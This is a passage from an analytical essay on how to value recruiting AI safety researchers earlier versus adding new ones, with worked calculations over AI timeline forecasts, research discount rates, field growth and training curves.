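|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 30 | 7% |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The table shows that relative value can rise while absolute value stays the same. Between the first row and the fifth, Ruth's gain stays at two years, but her share becomes about fifteen times as large because Daniel loses 28 of his thirty years.

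A funder choosing between the two kinds of recruit also has to consider what each costs. If finding and persuading a Daniel costs three times as much as admitting a Ruth, Daniels are better value when T is more than six years and Ruths when it is less. At exactly six years they are equally good value, because a Daniel adds three times as much research for three times the money. In general, the break-even T is the length of the delay multiplied by the ratio of a Daniel's cost to a Ruth's.

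Starting after the horizon counts the same as never starting, so as T shrinks, people with longer delays become equivalent to additional researchers first. Suppose a student would otherwise finish a five-year doctorate in another subject before entering AI safety. If T is four, the value of bringing their entry forward is the same whether they would have started after five years, after ten or not at all.

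When the horizon is very long, as at the other end of the table, T should be the length of time the person would stay in the field. Few people do research for more than about forty years, and many leave a field much sooner.

### If the date is uncertain

Nobody knows T, and the forecasts above range over decades. As with the start date, the solution is to give each possibility a probability and average the years. Suppose there is a 30% chance that research stops counting in one year, a 40% chance that it stops in four and a 30% chance that it stops in fifteen. These figures are invented, but like most published forecasts they combine a serious chance of a very early date with a long tail of later ones.

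| Years until research stops counting | Probability | Years added by Ruth | Years added by Daniel | Ruth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 15 | 30% | 2 | 15 | 13% |
| **Expected years** | | **1.7** | **6.4** | **27%** |

Ruth's expected gain is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.7 years. Daniel's is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 15, or 6.4 years. An earlier start is therefore worth 27% as much as an additional researcher.

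Averaging the percentages in the last column would give 0.3 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 13%, or 54%, which is twice the right answer. The average is wrong because the percentages are shares of different amounts. Ruth provides 100% of the one year of research Daniel does in the one-year case, but 13% of the fifteen years he does in the fifteen-year case.

The error can change a funding decision. Suppose a funder can afford either 100 people like Ruth or 50 like Daniel. Using the 54% figure, the funder would value the 100 Ruths as much as 54 Daniels and choose them. But the 100 Ruths would add 170 expected years of research, while the 50 Daniels would add 320.

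The 54% would be correct only if Daniel's whole contribution were worth the same whenever AI arrived. One year of research on a one-year timeline would then be worth as much as fifteen years of research on a fifteen-year timeline. Anyone who believes that research is worth more when time is short should include that in the calculation as an explicit weight, which they can then defend.

Another shortcut is to put a single typical date into the fixed-date formula. Using the example's average horizon of 6.4 years gives Ruth a gain of two years instead of the true 1.7, because it ignores the chance that AI arrives before her two years are up. Using the median horizon of four years gives her a share of 50%, nearly twice the true figure, because it ignores the long tail in which Daniel does most of his work.

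A quicker way to find the expected years is to add up the chance that each year of research will still count. In the example, the first year counts for certain. The second counts only if transformative AI has not arrived after one year, which is 70% likely, so Ruth's total is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 years. Daniel's total also includes years three and four, at 70% each, and the following eleven years, at 30% each, which brings it to 6.4 years.

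So the absolute value of Ruth's earlier start depends only on what happens in the next two years. Two forecasters who agree that AI is unlikely to arrive in that time will value it nearly equally, even if one expects AI in 2030 and the other in 2050, but they will disagree widely about Daniel.

The same sum can account for uncertainty about when Ruth would have started. If we again assume a 50% chance that she would have started two years later and a 20% chance that she would never have started, the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 6.4, or about 2.1 years. This is close to the 2.2 years from the six-year horizon.

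This sum treats the two dates as unrelated, but they are probably linked. If AI advances quickly over the next year, the news will push people like Ruth into the field sooner, with or without a fellowship. If she would have waited only one year in the four-year case, her expected gain from an earlier start falls from 1.7 years to 1.3. The fellowship would then gain her less time on the shorter timelines, where each year is a larger share of the time left.

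### A constant yearly risk

When there are many possible arrival dates, it is simpler to assume that transformative AI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already. The year in which it arrives counts as a full year of research.

If transformative AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived d years from now is (1 − h)^d. In that case, someone who starts then faces the same risk from that day on as someone starting today, and can expect to do just as much research. A start delayed by d years is therefore worth (1 − h)^d of a start today, and bringing it forward to today gains the remaining 1 − (1 − h)^d of an additional researcher's value.

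If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it doesn't arrive within two years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so Ruth's two years have 36% of Daniel's value. Daniel can expect 1/h years of research, or five in this case, so Ruth's expected gain is 36% of five years, or 1.8 years.

| Yearly chance that AI arrives (h) | Expected years added by Ruth | Expected years added by Daniel | Ruth's share |
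|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95 | 20 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10 | 19% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |

The top and bottom rows are close to the range of current opinion. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is equivalent to about 4% a year, and his median of 2038 to about 6%. A yearly chance of 50% is near the middle of the probabilities that Lifland and colleagues now give for top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027. Moving from the 5% row to the 50% row cuts Daniel's expected contribution by a factor of ten and Ruth's by less than a quarter.

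By the same formula, if the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is 20%, entering six months earlier is worth about 11% of the full value, and entering five years earlier is worth about 67%.

As of March, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was reasonably close to a constant yearly risk. Ord breaks it down by presidential term, with a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If it has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in a given year is about 11% in the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after that.

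The November forecasts fit the formula less well. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AI in 2027 probably doesn't expect the chance to stay at 50% every year until AI arrives. If 2027 and 2028 passed without it, they would suspect they had missed some obstacle and lower their estimate. Suppose the chance is 50% in each of the first two years and 10% a year after that. Ruth still gains 1.5 expected years, but Daniel's total rises from two to four, because there is a 25% chance that AI hasn't arrived after two years, in which case he gets ten more on average. Her share falls from 75% to 38%. Estimating h from only the next year or two therefore tends to overstate the share.

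### Planning for one timeline or for many

These formulas assume that Ruth should start as soon as she can, but one well-known piece of advice to newcomers could lead her to wait. The forum post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* addresses people who come to believe in short timelines and drop everything to work on projects that might produce results in time. According to the post, many of them probably lack the research experience to contribute much on a short timeline. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the largest value.

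The newcomer first writes down how likely artificial general intelligence is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would lower the risk of catastrophe, multiply that reduction by the probability of the plan's date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

In Ruth's case, suppose she could start research now or spend two years on a degree that would make each later year of her research 30% more valuable. With the same invented dates as before, and measuring value in years of her research without the degree, the two plans compare like this:

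| Years until research stops counting | Probability | Start now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 30% | 15 | 16.9 |
| **Expected value** | | **6.4** | **6.1** |

Starting now is the better plan if transformative AI arrives in one or four years, and the degree is better if it arrives in fifteen. Starting now has the higher expected value, but this method favors the degree for Ruth because the best results for the three dates, weighted by probability, are 0.3, 1.6 and 5.1. The method is wrong because it counts each plan's value only on the date the plan was made for. It leaves out that starting now is nearly as good as the degree if AI takes fifteen years, and that the degree is worthless if AI takes one.

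The "~" in the title allows for some of this. The writer suggests that risk-averse people should choose a plan that does some good on all three dates, and that they might blend the plans. A stricter version would score every plan on every date and add up the results, as the table does. For Ruth, the degree would then be worth the delay only if it made her later years of work at least about 36% more valuable.

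If transformative AI has a constant yearly chance h of arriving, starting two years later is worth (1 − h)² times as much as starting today. A two-year degree therefore has to make a researcher about 1.23 times as productive to break even if h is 10%, and four times as productive if h is 50%, which few degrees would do.

Commenters on the post also questioned the premise. One thought that newcomers overestimate how many years of experience they need, since a few people had made useful contributions in their first year, though most of them had a background in machine learning. Another pointed out that the choice of plan affects how soon a person learns whether they are good at research. Ruth would find out within months of starting, but might not for two years if she took the degree first.

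Ord objects to planning around any single date. He thinks people should hold "broad timelines", a wide spread of probabilities across dates, because informed forecasters disagree so much and many of them are very uncertain themselves. He gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

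His examples of work that pays off late include doctorates, major career changes and training promising students in AI safety. He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people already working on AI safety hedge heavily and may even be betting on early arrival. He also accepts that there is a reason to favour work now, because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

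Ord's 80% depends on his own forecast. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 is 35–65%, and a five-year project would keep at most 35–65% of its value, probably much less. But Ord's averaging works with any forecast. It also suits Ruth's decision better than the argmax method does. If she starts now, she will be doing research whether AI arrives in two years or in twenty, and she gives up whatever the degree would have added. Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans for the field as a whole. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than there would be if the critical events came in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they come later.

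If transformative AI arrives within a few years, most of a nineteen-year-old student's career will come afterwards, so recruiting them seems hardly worthwhile. Some people argue for recruiting such students anyway, because it is also worth planning for outcomes in which governments or companies slow AI down. In those outcomes there is more time, and it would be very useful to have a generation of people who had taken the risks seriously since university.

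The calculation can include a deliberate slowdown as one more possible date. Lifland and colleagues call for a slowdown but assume no substantial one, so their forecast does not already include it. Suppose that the invented spread of one, four and fifteen years applies if nobody slows AI, that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and that research would keep counting for thirty years in a slowdown. Daniel's expected contribution is then 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 30, or 11.1 years, up from 6.4. Ruth's is 0.8 × 1.7 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.76 years, up from 1.7. Her contribution falls from 27% to 16% of his.

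The argument is therefore a good reason to recruit students who would otherwise never enter the field, but it adds almost nothing to the case for starting earlier. The size of the effect depends on the 20% chance of a slowdown, which people may be tempted to exaggerate if they focus on the scenarios where they could still succeed. With a 5% chance, Daniel's total would be 7.6 years. A slowdown would also give the world time to change. Ord thinks that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, different core technologies and a very different public mood about AI, so he is less keen on work that depends on the details of the present. A student recruited for a thirty-year career would probably gain more from general research skills than from expertise in today's models.

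## Deciding whether an early year of research is worth more than a late one

The calculation so far gives every year of research before the horizon the same weight. But a year of research in 2027 may do more or less good than one in 2030, and an earlier start adds only the earliest years. Weighting the years differently can therefore change Ruth's value relative to Daniel's considerably.

The simplest way to weight research by when it happens is to use a research discount rate, the percentage by which a year of research starting next year is worth less than one starting today. The Center for AI Safety, which does AI safety research and field-building, uses a rate of 20% in its models of field-building programmes. At that rate, a year of research is worth 80% as much if it starts in one year, 64% if it starts in two and 51% if it starts in three.

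A research discount rate has the same arithmetic as a constant yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. At 20%, a two-year delay again loses 36% of the value of an endless stream of research, and a three-year delay loses 49%. But a discount rate lowers the value of late research even if that research is certain to happen, whereas a chance of arrival lowers it because the research may never happen.

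The rate has a large effect over longer periods. At 20%, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student now halfway through an undergraduate degree would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research will be more valuable later has a negative rate. At minus 20%, a year of research today is worth 0.23 of a year done eight years from now.

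For Ruth and Daniel, with the invented horizon of six years, the results are as follows (in research years starting today):

| Research discount rate | Value of Ruth's two added years | Value of Daniel's six | Ruth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 49% |
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| minus 20% | 2.2 | 9.9 | 22% |

The value of Ruth's work hardly changes with the discount rate because her two years are so close to the present. The rate matters much more to a funder choosing between Ruth and Daniel than to Ruth. A negative rate also needs a time horizon, because otherwise Daniel's later years would keep growing in value and his total would be infinite.

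### Ord's argument for doing research late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when work to prevent the worst catastrophes does the most good. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. She could have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

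Ord sets four considerations against this:

- **Course setting** means working out whether the overall effort is going in the right direction. Correcting a mistake early saves more wasted work.
- **Self-improvement** covers education, better organisation and anything else that makes later work more productive at little continuing cost. The earlier it happens, the more years benefit from it.
- **Growth** means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or persuading others to join. Ord thinks that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours.
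- **Serial depth** means that some research has to happen in stages, each of which needs the one before. Adding people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others.

He concluded that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come early and that most research on specific risks should come later. He allowed for some early research if it helped people choose a direction, gave the subject academic credibility or kept a movement going. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value if done early.

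These conclusions depended on long timelines. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents ranked in the top 100 AI researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be at least 25 to 35 years away.

If his tenfold penalty for early research built up evenly over that wait, it would be equivalent to a research discount rate of between minus 7% and minus 10%. At that rate, with only three years to go, research done now would be worth about a fifth less than research done at the end. The penalty may build up unevenly, since people might learn most of what they need to know in the last year or two, but three years leaves much less time in which to choose the wrong problem.

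Short timelines also weaken Ord's arguments for growth. Money that earns a few per cent a year takes two or three decades to double. A movement that grows by 25% a year will roughly double in three years, whereas over thirty years it could keep growing until it ran out of people to persuade. Serial depth, however, matters more. In the business examples Ord knew of, the stages took a couple of years at most, which is no reason to hurry if the deadline is thirty years away. But if it is three years away, a project with two years of consecutive stages has to begin within a year, and Ruth would miss the start if she waited.

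Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to building flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years should conclude that it is time for specialist technical work. Ord's own median of 2038 is about twelve years away, which leaves some time for the earlier kinds of work.

In his categories, the organisers who run Ruth's fellowship are working on growth, which he would put early, but her own two years are specific research, which in 2014 he would have put late.

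### Why the Center for AI Safety uses 20%

The Center for AI Safety observes that research topics within machine learning often grow exponentially at first. A topic is therefore much more neglected in its early years, so good research then contributes more that would not otherwise have been done. Early researchers also have more influence over where the topic goes, because each may be one of three people working on it rather than one of three hundred. For example, the Center thinks it reasonable that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, would now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It also finds 30% plausible, and adds that shorter timelines would be a further reason for a higher rate.

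The Center acknowledges that others disagree, arguing that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, neither of which exists yet. It replies that developers are increasingly likely to build artificial general intelligence with deep learning, and large language models in particular, so researchers can already study small versions of the problems. It expects current work on honesty, transparency and tests for dangerous capabilities to carry over significantly, and expects benchmarks to remain useful even if developers change how they build AI.

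The reply shows that early research isn't wasted, but not that it is worth 20% more. The Center accepts that advanced models make safety research more relevant. For example, it expected research on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once agents built on language models were established. Such agents are now widely used, so by the Center's reasoning, a year of that research is worth more in 2026 than it was before they appeared, and the next generation of models may raise its value again.

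The interpretability example is also about starting a new topic, while Ruth would be joining a field of more than a thousand people. Starting two years earlier probably won't give her a founder's influence unless she chooses a topic that hardly anyone works on.

### If only the total amount of work matters

Whether early research is worth more than late research depends on how research improves safety. If only the total amount of work done before transformative AI arrives matters, an early year is worth the same as a late one, and the research discount rate is zero.

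Early researchers get the easiest and most valuable problems, but that alone doesn't make an early year of research add more than a late one. Suppose there are three problems, worth 10, 6 and 3 points, and each researcher solves one a year, taking the most valuable one left. One researcher will be at work in each of the next two years, and without Ruth they would solve the 10-point and 6-point problems. Ruth can add a year of work either this year or next. If she works this year, she and this year's researcher solve the 10-point and 6-point problems, and next year's researcher solves the 3-point problem. If she works next year, this year's researcher solves the 10-point problem, and she and next year's researcher solve the other two. All three are solved either way, so her year adds 3 points whenever she does it.

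If Ruth started early, she could solve a more valuable problem than if she started late. But she would be taking that problem from someone else, who would then have to work on a less valuable one. The Center's argument from neglectedness therefore fails unless her early work attracts more people or her solution does some good before the deadline. For example, a safety test that companies could use on this year's models might prevent harm this year.

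### If researchers crowd one another within a year

An early year is worth more than a late one if the amount of useful work available at any given time is limited. Researchers may need the same computers, access to the same new models or the attention of the same few people at AI companies, and an opportunity that nobody takes this year may be gone by the next.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of value. One more researcher then adds value proportional to 1/n, where n is the number already working that year. If the field grows by 25% a year, one more researcher next year adds 1/1.25, or 80%, as much value as one more this year, so the research discount rate is 20%.

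For a field that grows at a rate g, the formula is 1 − 1/(1 + g), which gives the Center's 30% only if the field grows about 43% a year.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how fast the field has grown. It lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, for a total of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 grows by 21% a year, and non-technical staff grew by about 30% a year. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone who helped build MATS, puts the growth of "deployed research talent" at 25% a year. At that rate, one researcher's share of the field's talent falls by 20% a year.

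These rates may be too low. The fitted curve uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it was founded, and the author agreed with a commenter that the resulting figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. If the early figures are too high, the true growth was faster. The same author's earlier count found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. An increase from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is about 40% a year, though part of it comes from including more organisations in the later count.

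| Estimate | Yearly growth | Research discount rate with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 21% | 17% |
| Deployed research talent, from the MATS post | 25% | 20% |
| Non-technical staff, fitted curve | 30% | 23% |
| All staff, 2022 count against 2025 count | 40% | 29% |

Growth could be much faster from now on. If half of the roughly 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 went into full-time work, the field would nearly double in a year and the formula would give a rate close to 50%. But there may not be places for them all. According to the MATS post, fellowship applications are growing by 80% a year, while the number of people at work is growing by only 25%.

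Several commenters thought the count missed people, and one estimated from past revisions that it could be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. An undercount doesn't affect the discount rate as long as it misses about the same share each year, because the formula depends only on growth.

The logarithmic assumption matters as much as the growth figure, because crowding is milder if returns diminish more slowly. One published guess is that doubling the money spent on safety research in a year produces 1.23 times as much progress. If the same holds for the number of researchers, growth of 25% a year implies a rate of about 14% instead of 20%.

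Interviews by MATS Research in late 2025 provide some evidence of crowding. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders interviewed indicated that a shortage of senior people was holding back technical organisations, because each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. But crowding produces a positive discount rate only if it gets worse as the field grows. If the number of mentors grows as fast as the number of newcomers, next year's newcomer will find the same shortage as this year's. The stronger case for a positive rate comes from things that don't grow with the field, such as the number of leading AI companies that might adopt a safety method.

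### If research is worth more near the end

The third possibility is that research is worth most when it is done closest in time to the systems that cause the risk. Researchers could then study those systems directly, with better tools, instead of guessing what they will be like. On this view the research discount rate is negative.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) also made a rough estimate of how quickly safety research goes out of date. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on then-current language models would still be useful if artificial general intelligence did not come until 2050, and used a loss of about 3% a year in their calculations. Ord's tenfold penalty is equivalent to a loss of 7% to 10% a year. Neither figure comes from data, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each input, "sometimes no more".

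The effects of crowding and nearness multiply. If next year's research is worth 20% less because of crowding but 8% more because it is closer to the final systems, it is worth 0.8 × 1.08, or about 86%, as much as this year's, which is a combined discount rate of about 14%. With logarithmic returns, an early year is therefore worth more as long as the field is growing faster than the usefulness of an average year's research. At 25% growth, research would have to become more than 25% more useful each year for waiting to be better.

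A later year of research could well be worth more than an earlier one. AI models now change so much in a year that a project designed around this year's models might be obsolete by the time it is finished, and a project that starts next year could be twice as useful. Forecasters who expect rapid progress have to take this possibility seriously, because the progress that shortens the time left also makes today's models a poorer guide to the models at the end of that time.

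*“Endgame safety” for AGI* accepts that researchers working shortly before artificial general intelligence arrives will know more about how it works, but argues that they will be under severe time pressure, because if they don't deploy their system soon, someone else will. A year of research at that point may therefore leave less time for careful work than a year now.

The other reply is that early research can make later research more productive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) considers a period in which AI does much of the research under human supervision. If the AI's work multiplies people's expertise, each unit of experience gained today could be worth ten times as much in that period, but not if the AI's work merely adds to what people do. On the multiplicative view, Ruth should spend the early years learning a problem well enough to judge an AI's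 work on it, or improving methods for supervising AI systems.

A constant negative discount rate is also a poor way to represent the value of being near the end if nobody knows when the end will be. At minus 20%, a year of research that starts in fourteen years is worth about 13 times as much as one that starts today. The rate weights a year by its distance from today, not by its closeness to the final systems. If transformative AI arrives after one year, the coming year is the final one and should get the full weight. Counting back from the date of arrival avoids this error.

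### Short timelines against long ones

The research discount rate is used to compare different years on the same timeline. An evaluator who is uncertain about the date of transformative AI also has to compare the same year on different timelines, because a year of research may do more good if AI comes soon.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for human-level AI arriving within twenty years with work for its arrival in the fifty years after that. He argues that if we don't know how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done before the deadline. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to that total. Fewer people will have worked on the problem if the deadline comes early, so each person's contribution counts for more.

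He compared the two cases by multiplying three ratios, using the median guesses of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work for the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what would help.
- The later case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Together, these factors make a unit of work for the early case about 3.3 times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), assuming that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later.

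Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially from what it already has. An extra 1% of work today then remains an extra 1% whenever the deadline comes. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received, and the median guess was that the later one had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two results and tentatively concluded that the early case deserved more attention than it was getting.

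Guesses at the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt noted that one person's figures could reverse another's conclusion. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the logarithmic assumption. Of the guesses, the probabilities have changed most since 2015. If the two cases had been equally likely and the other guesses had stayed the same, work for the early case would have been 15 times as valuable on the first assumption and 3 times as valuable on the second.

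His first assumption provides the explicit weight missing from the average over uncertain dates. With the same invented spread of one, four and fifteen years, if the field has always grown by 25% a year and continues to, people will have done about 23 times as much research in total by the end of the fifteenth year as by the end of the first. A year of Ruth's work is therefore worth only about 4% as much on the fifteen-year timeline as on the one-year timeline.

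The table compares this with the other ways of weighting the years, using the same spread of dates.

| How much a year of research is worth | Ruth's share of Daniel's value |
|---|---|
| The same in every year | 27% |
| 20% less for each year after this one | 53% |
| Less the more total work people do before AI arrives | 56% |
| 20% more for each year after this one | 8% |
| 20% more for each year closer to AI's arrival | 27% |

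Ruth's share doubles in the second and third rows because both put most of the weight on the next few years. The last two rows both favor late research, but the result depends heavily on where the counting starts. The fourth row gives an enormous weight to the last years of a fifteen-year timeline, while the fifth gives the final year the same weight whenever it comes. In the fifth row, Ruth's share happens to be the same as with equal weights. Her early years count for little on long timelines but for a lot on short ones, where they are nearest the end.

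Forethought agrees that short timelines are more neglected, but points out that longer ones give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. It also thinks that, if an AI takeover is avoided, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than if it did so by the end of 2027. A researcher's work would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more on the short timeline to be worth as much. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once meet this condition, and that funders do better on the longer timeline because spending large sums well takes time. Ruth is somewhere between the two, since she can start at once but has no experience.

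### Models of when to spend money

Funders face a similar choice between acting now and later, and there are more detailed models of it. Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the money available for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence goes well. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over how companies develop AI, or save and earn interest. Spending has diminishing returns within each year. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so spending does little at first, then a lot, then little again.

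They found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year in the decade to 2030, compared with the 3% at most that they thought funders were spending. The highest figure was for a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem, and the lowest were for a median of 2050. Saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one made sense only occasionally, for instance when the safety problem was hard but a few decades of preparation could make it solvable.

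These results depend on about forty inputs, most of them guesses. The authors think the model's biggest weakness is that it largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI, and the method doesn't always find the best schedule. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and gets much lower figures, with the best rate of spending never above 5% a year even on aggressive timelines. Its author says this model is wrong, though perhaps still right in the ways that matter. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, but how much faster differs widely.

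The case for acting early is stronger for Ruth than for a funder. A funder can keep this year's money and spend it next year with interest. Cook and Corlouer still recommend spending faster, even though they start with growth of 20% a year, which is a strong reason to wait. Ruth can't save a year of research for later, though she can use the year to learn something or save money that lets her do better work afterward. Her two years at the software firm might bring a little of both, so she should compare those benefits with the research she would otherwise do in that time.

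### Counting timelines twice

A discount rate and a chance that transformative AI arrives can both apply to the same year of research. Suppose crowding makes next year's research worth 20% less and there is a 20% chance each year that AI arrives first. Next year's research is then worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, as much as this year's. Research two years from now is worth 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%, as much, so delaying an endless career by two years loses 59% of its value. Adding the two rates to get 40% would slightly overstate the loss, at 64%.

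The larger mistake is to count timelines twice, once in the discount rate and again as a separate chance that AI has arrived. This happens easily because people often give a single rate without saying what it includes. The Center for AI Safety justifies its 20% rate by the growth of research topics, but mentions short timelines as a reason for a higher one. An evaluator might raise the rate to 30% for that reason and then also multiply by the chance that AI has not yet arrived.

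| What the evaluator uses | Value of next year's research | Lost in a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for crowding alone | 80% | 36% |
| 20% for crowding and a 20% chance of arrival | 64% | 59% |
| 30% that already allows for timelines | 70% | 51% |
| The same 30%, and a 20% chance of arrival again | 56% | 69% |

The last row is wrong because it counts timelines twice, which makes an earlier start look better than it does under either correct method. The mistake also matters for Ruth's choice. At the 30% rate, a two-year degree would have to make her about twice as productive to be worth the delay, but if she counted timelines twice, it would have to make her more than three times as productive.

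Cook and Corlouer avoid counting AI's arrival twice by having users enter their forecast of it separately. Their discount rate of 2% a year covers other catastrophes and unforeseen events that would make the work useless. An evaluator who has only a single rate can ask what it would be if transformative AI were certain not to arrive for thirty years, and combine that rate with a forecast. If it would be zero, the original rate reflected only a forecast of AI's arrival.

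Neglectedness is just as easy to count twice. The discount rate for crowding and Cotton-Barratt's weight on early arrival both favour early work because fewer people are doing it, though they make different assumptions about how returns diminish. Multiplying them would credit Ruth twice for the same shortage of researchers. Double counting is also a risk in the Center's interpretability example, in which an earlier start is valuable because it brings in more researchers. If an evaluator uses a rate of 20% for that reason, the rate already includes the people who later enter the field because of Ruth, and adding them separately would count them twice.

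## Allowing for training time and for the automation of research

Newcomers usually produce much less than experienced researchers, but the calculation has so far assumed that Ruth and Daniel produce as much in their first week as in their sixth year. The training curve describes how a newcomer's output rises with years in the field, as a fraction of an experienced researcher's. A calculator published online in 2026, which estimates the value of an AI safety career for someone leaving university, puts a newcomer's output at 0.30 of the average researcher's in each of the first two years, 0.70 in the third and fourth, and 0.80 after that. Multiplying each researcher-year by its fraction gives adjusted years. The first four years of a career come to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7, or 2.0 adjusted years.

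It is tempting to multiply Ruth's two added years by 0.30, because the fellowship replaces two years at a software firm with two years as a trainee. That would credit it with only 0.6 of an adjusted year. But Ruth also reaches her third year with two years of experience that she would otherwise have lacked, and she stays ahead for years afterwards. With the invented horizon of six years, her output looks like this:

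| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with the fellowship | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Ruth, without it | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| **Added** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **1.6** |

The 1.6 equals Ruth's output in the fifth and sixth years of her career. She goes through the trainee years whenever she starts, so starting earlier adds productive years at the end of her career.

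| Years until research stops counting | Added by Ruth | Added by Daniel | Ruth's share | Ruth's share without the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 77% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 70% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 24% | 20% |

The curve raises the value of Ruth's career relative to Daniel's most when the horizon is about four years. But it lowers the absolute value of both careers, especially when the horizon is shortest. With two years left, Ruth's career is worth as much as Daniel's, but neither adds more than 0.6 adjusted years.

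When the date of transformative AI is uncertain, allowing for training time and automation can leave Ruth's share unchanged. With the invented spread of one, four and fifteen years, her expected gain falls from 1.7 years to 1.1 adjusted years and Daniel's from 6.4 to 4.1, so her share stays at 27%. If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, her share depends only on that chance, whatever the shape of the curve. At 20% a year, her share stays at 36%, but her expected gain falls from 1.8 years to 1.1.

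The curve also makes her gain more sensitive to the forecast. Raising the yearly chance from 5% to 50% cuts the gain from 1.4 adjusted years to 0.6, because on very short timelines she never gets past the trainee years. Without the curve, the same change cut it from 1.95 years to 1.5. The research discount rate also matters more, since half of the gain in the six-year example comes in the third and fourth years. The gain is 1.1 at a rate of 20% and 2.4 at minus 20%, compared with a range of 1.8 to 2.2 without the curve.

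### Where the multipliers come from

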